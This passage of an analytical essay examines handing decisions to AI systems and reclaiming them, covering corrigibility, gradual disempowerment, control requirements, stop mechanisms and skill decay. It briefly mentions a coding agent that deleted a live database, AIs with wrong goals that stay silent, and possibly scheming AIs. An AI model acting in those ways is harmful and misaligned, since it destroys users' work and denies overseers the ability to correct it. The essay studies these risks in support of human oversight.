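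The manager also has to notice the rejected claims. An AI that accepts shutdown does not necessarily ask before it acts, so it may go on making mistakes until someone tells it to stop. If nobody left at the company can tell a valid claim from an invalid one, that order may never come, even though the AI is corrigible.

When the AI does ask first, unconditional deference makes human skill more important, because the AI no longer protects people from their own errors. With p at 0.95, waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 9 points. If her error rate rises to 30%, waiting is worth only 6.5. An AI that defers only when deferring gives a better result would have taken the decision out of her control long before then. If the AI always defers, she stays in control, but 2.5 points are lost each time. Her employer may then decide that this loss is too large and remove the approval step,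 and the AI would not resist.

A corrigible AI would carry out an order to return work to people gradually, and it could train them by setting practice cases and marking their answers. An insurer might need a year or two of hiring and training to do this, and a whole society would need far more elaborate plans. The insurer has to give the order while it still employs people who can check whether the AI is marking the answers correctly.

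## Handing major decisions to AI systems and taking them back

An insurer that has lost its claims staff may still be able to hire replacements from a competitor. If every insurer has made the same choice, or a government has handed its most important decisions to AI systems, there may be nobody left to hire. In 2026, AI researchers and forecasters debated what people would give up in a handoff on that scale and whether they could get it back.

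### Trust and decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on AI systems not to betray them, even though the systems could. They hand over decisions when the AI systems in effect choose what happens, even if a person still approves each choice. A programmer who lets an AI write most of her code has handed over a little trust, because it could insert a security flaw that she wouldn't notice. If she also accepts every design it proposes that isn't obviously absurd, she has handed over decisions too.

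Kokotajlo compares the second kind to a child king who trusts a grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the king has formal authority and the vizier has real authority.

A child king can catch up with his vizier as he grows up, because the vizier's abilities stay much the same. People who supervise AI systems are in a worse position, because their own abilities stay the same while the systems keep improving.

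*AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, includes an adult version of the child king. By July 2028 in the story, a human committee has the right to overrule a group of superintelligent AIs. Whenever the committee had objected, the AIs patiently explained its mistake, and the members eventually agreed that they had only wasted time. So they raise no objection when the AIs negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related effect that aviation researchers call an *authority gradient*, in which a large gap in experience or rank discourages the junior person from speaking up. In the scenario, the committee members stay silent although they are formally in charge, and they may even be right to defer each time.

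People can also trust an AI without wanting it to decide. Kokotajlo imagines a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but has such a different attitude to risk that hiring her would be a mistake. His group expects powerful people to trust AIs too early, while the danger is still high, and to hand over decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly slows things down.

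One reader objected that the line is too blurred for a handoff to count as a distinct event. A company's employees could together destroy it, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, yet nobody would say that shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight exists, and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. Kokotajlo had already said that both kinds of handoff were matters of degree, and he admitted that the comparison with shareholders left him dissatisfied with his terms. Another reader pointed out that a president who makes every decision himself, but bases them all on an AI's briefings, may have handed over more than he realises.

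The objection is serious for anyone writing an exit condition, because if no single moment marks the handoff, nobody knows when to check that a way back exists. Approval records will not show whether the handoff has happened. If a committee amends 30% of an AI's proposals in the first year and 1% in the fifth, the AI may have improved, or the members may have stopped reading the proposals.

### Why AI systems might give decisions back

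AI systems that act in people's interests might return decisions without being asked. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was exaggerated. They might have finished a limited job, such as ending an arms race or preventing a coup. Or they might find that continuing would require them to become more capable, or to enter situations so unfamiliar that they could not ensure their own good behaviour. Even AIs with the wrong goals might be honest enough to say so and step down.

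People who take these possibilities seriously advise against dismantling human decision-making institutions during a handoff. That is sensible, but in every case the AI still decides whether the condition for giving control back has been met. The limited job is the most promising case because people could see for themselves whether the arms race had ended. A dishonest AI would stay silent, as would an AI with nothing to report, so nobody should rely on an AI with the wrong goals to confess.

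A critic replied that keeping the institutions is not enough, because they can continue to exist while the people in them lose the competence to take over. During a handoff, people would mostly answer the AIs' questions, comment on proposals and explain what they valued. Reviewing proposals exercises their judgement of someone else's solutions but gives them no practice in generating options, ranking them, choosing under pressure and carrying out the choice. People also tend to hand over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that built their judgement. Nobody notices the loss, because reviewers can still sound competent for years. Paying to maintain spare human skill also seems more wasteful as the AIs perform better.

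Shen and Tamkin's coding trial gives this reply some support where people are new to the work. Experienced officials might remain good judges for a long time, but they retire, so a ministry could lose most of its experience even if nobody forgot anything. If 8% of its staff left every year (an invented figure), 43% of those in post after ten years would have worked there before the handoff, and only 19% after twenty.

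### What a central bank would need

Taking decisions back from an AI system requires more than the legal power to do so. At a hypothetical central bank, an AI has set interest rates and arranged emergency loans to banks for ten years, while a nine-person committee has signed every decision. The committee can take over at any meeting by majority vote, and in the tenth year it does. Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for being in control, and the committee could fail any of them while keeping all its legal powers.

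It must be able to set goals that it can plausibly reach, and replace them when they fail. The law gives it a target of 2% inflation. For ten years the AI has chosen the smaller goals needed to pursue that target, such as how quickly to bring inflation down and how much unemployment to accept on the way. The members can probably meet at least part of this requirement, because they can argue about unemployment without being expert forecasters. But they may not recognise when a smaller goal can no longer be reached.

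It also needs a working *control loop*, a repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. The committee could still act, since commercial banks have to accept its rate. Observing would be harder if the bank had cancelled its old business surveys as redundant because the AI followed millions of payments a day. To decide well, the members need a good model of the economy, a point that Chin and colleagues take from a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, but the only current model may be the AI's. The committee could ask the AI for forecasts, but it would then depend on the AI, like the president who relies on its briefings.

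The third requirement is enough variety of response to deal with whatever disturbs the economy. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. The committee can lend to a failing bank at midnight, but its nine members have never done so and may hesitate until morning, by which time depositors have emptied the bank. Variety also includes speed. A heating system with a powerful boiler fails if its thermostat checks the room once a year, and a committee that meets eight times a year may fail in the same way if the AI had been adjusting its loans every hour.

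Finally, the people and systems that carry out parts of the work must pursue goals that serve the whole. Over ten years, commercial banks have tuned their AI systems to anticipate the central bank's. If those systems treat a slower human decision as a sign of trouble, they may cut lending just when the committee wants more of it. The committee could order the banks to switch them off, but the banks would then respond more slowly to a crisis. Chin and colleagues describe a general form of this trade-off, in which forcing the parts of a system to conform usually reduces what they can do.

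In this example, the committee would be most likely to fail at observing and at variety. A crisis would expose the lack of variety within hours, but the members might take much longer to realise that they were working from poor data. Chin and colleagues note that a group can be in control of one goal but not another. The committee might keep inflation near its target in a calm year and still be unable to stop a bank run, so it would do better to take back interest rates first and emergency lending later. The framework helps to find such gaps but does not measure them, because people must decide in each setting what counts as reaching a goal reliably.

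### Losing the leverage to demand a handback

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over a whole society step by step, without any AI seizing power. As AI systems take over more of the work in the economy, culture and government, each needs people less and so has less reason to serve them.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxes on AI, argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. Suppose a state gets 70% of its revenue from people's work. A general strike that stopped this income for a month would cost it about 6% of a year's revenue. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and work brought in only 5%, the same strike would cost about 0.4%. Citizens would have the same right to demand control back, but the government would lose far less revenue by ignoring them.

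The paper compares this to states that depend on oil revenue, and claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia illustrates the argument better than a poor country would, because it shows that people can be well off and still have little influence. The state spends heavily on its citizens but does not let them elect a national government.

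Norway is a counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was a democracy long before it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore protect citizens after they lose some economic leverage. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and advanced AI could reduce all of those needs at once.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer if voters act early, while the state still depends on them. It is weaker later on, because it relies on governments continuing to do what voters want, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

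*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, people might still do enough of the work to keep their leverage. This is a fair objection to a forecast spanning decades, but nothing in the figures for 2026 suggests a pause. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first against teams of people and AI assistants, and only later against AI agents working alone. If so, workers who use AI well would keep their leverage longer than others, and might see less reason to worry.

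No country yet gets most of its revenue from AI, so the argument rests on theory and on comparisons like the one with oil. Delegation alone is not disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the loss of influence becomes permanent only when people no longer have realistic ways to restore it, such as effective decision rights or a replacement for the AI. Under gradual disempowerment, those rights would remain in the constitution but become ineffective, so people could not use them to take back control.

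### Stopping within 35 seconds and resuming by hand

AI companies already delegate a good deal of their own research to AI systems, and they have worked hard to be able to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models working across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. The design is sound because the models' output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

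The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents in which AI agents failed the people who used or encountered them. It concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent does before it next involves a person. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's live database, and he learned of it only afterwards, so even a switch that worked in one second would not have helped him. The incidents come from public collections of failures, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

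According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that in October its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimate does not show whether OpenAI's researchers could do the same tasks if the agents stopped, since nobody tested the researchers without them.

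The earlier model of skill decay gives a rough idea of what could happen. The table assumes that people give every task to an agent first and do whatever it fails to finish themselves. The success rates are OpenAI's, and the rest is illustrative.

| Research task | Agents finish without help | Practice share left for people | Years until skill falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 0.77 | never |
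| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 0.54 | 10.0 |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 0.65 | 18.5 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 0.21 | 4.5 |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 0.75 | never |

On these assumptions, seven months of progress were enough to lower the practice share for two-to-four-hour tasks from a level that keeps skill above the threshold forever to one that does not. People would first lose the skill of watching a training run. This is the observing part of the control loop, which they would need to notice that something was wrong.

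Researchers may get more practice than the table suggests if they keep some tasks for themselves, or less if they only correct an agent halfway through a task instead of doing all of it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People also set the research priorities and decided whether to pause or release a system. So they were still practising setting goals and correcting agents, but not necessarily carrying out the tasks.

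Fortune also reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours, in which staff helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now did much of that. The saving was reasonable, but less experienced people also learnt from colleagues in those hours, and the teams would have to restart them if the agents were withdrawn. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. People working by hand could not keep up that volume even if they had forgotten nothing, so going back to manual work would mean doing much less research. OpenAI would need something like the AI-off drills proposed for chemical plants to find out how much less.

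STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has tried to protect understanding instead. In explaining its new policies, the 2027 programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

This should help the field, because if somebody understands each new result, people can still build on it and may catch an error. But an author can rehearse a video with an AI's help, and live questions would be harder to prepare for. Explaining a proof is also more like reviewing one than producing one. A mathematician could explain an AI's proof very well and still have no idea how to start on the next problem without an AI, which is the loss that the critic of handoff warned about.

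### The case for deferring to AI

Some researchers accept most of these dangers and still think deferring to AI may be right. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt defines deferring as letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing outside threats and choosing the strategy. He thinks this is probably the best available plan if developers are in a great hurry and cannot get more time. He also says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that having more time would be much better.

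Greenblatt would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires, because people can check weaker systems more easily and such systems are less likely to be plotting against them. He also expects people to defer on some tasks well before others. If the first AIs were good enough, they would improve the judgement and reliability of the next ones, and those would do the same for their successors. He calls this a *basin of good deference*, but says it is unclear how it would work or how hard it would be to reach. He puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks at perhaps over 90%, given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers.

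That month would give supervisors very little time. Greenblatt suggests that AIs about as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, one AI would do two and a half years of human work in a month. If a committee took a month to consider an objection, the AIs would long since have built on the work in question.

His plan does include a way for people to take decisions back. The AIs would stay correctable by some group of people or a body that people ultimately run, and they would leave long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, to people. This is more realistic than asking people to resume the technical work. Citizens can have a view on how they should be governed without knowing how to train an AI, although they would need a way to learn about their options that did not depend entirely on the AIs.

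The argument for deferring to AIs depends on there being no time to wait, and the company that wants to go ahead may be the one that decides whether that is true. That resembles a president declaring an emergency that gives him more power. Greenblatt's position is still reasonable in a true emergency, because refusing to defer can also end in disaster if a rival with less careful AIs goes first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, Greenblatt added that handing over trust might be right even with a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo had allowed for this too, but urged people not to treat it as normal.

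### Handoffs that nobody should reverse

A few proposals deliberately leave out the exit. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China might want AIs to enforce a permanent agreement to respect each other's sovereignty, since neither side can trust people to keep their word but both might trust suitably designed AIs. Such an agreement loses much of its value if either government can cancel it. One of his readers went further and argued that people cannot be trusted with weapons of mass destruction in the long run, because each year brings another chance that someone will use them.

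Small risks add up over time. Suppose, using an invented figure, that people have a 0.5% chance of destroying civilisation in any given year. The chance over 200 years is then 63%. Suppose also that permanent AI control would remove this risk but have a 20% chance of going just as badly wrong. Without the handoff, the risk from people would reach 20% in about 45 years, so the handoff would be safer over any longer period.

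But the same numbers also support waiting. Ten more years of human control would add a risk of about 5%. If research in those years could cut the chance of a failed handoff from 20% to below about 16%, people would be safer handing over later. A reversible handoff would not need such a low failure rate at the start, because people could correct at least some failures afterwards. An irreversible one should therefore meet a much higher standard of evidence.

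Two governments could agree by treaty that the AIs would return control only if both asked for it. This falls between a permanent handoff and one that either side can end. Neither government could cheat by withdrawing alone, and together they could still correct a mistake. The arrangement would not satisfy someone who thinks no government should ever hold such weapons again. It would also work only if both countries still had officers who knew how to guard the weapons without the AIs.
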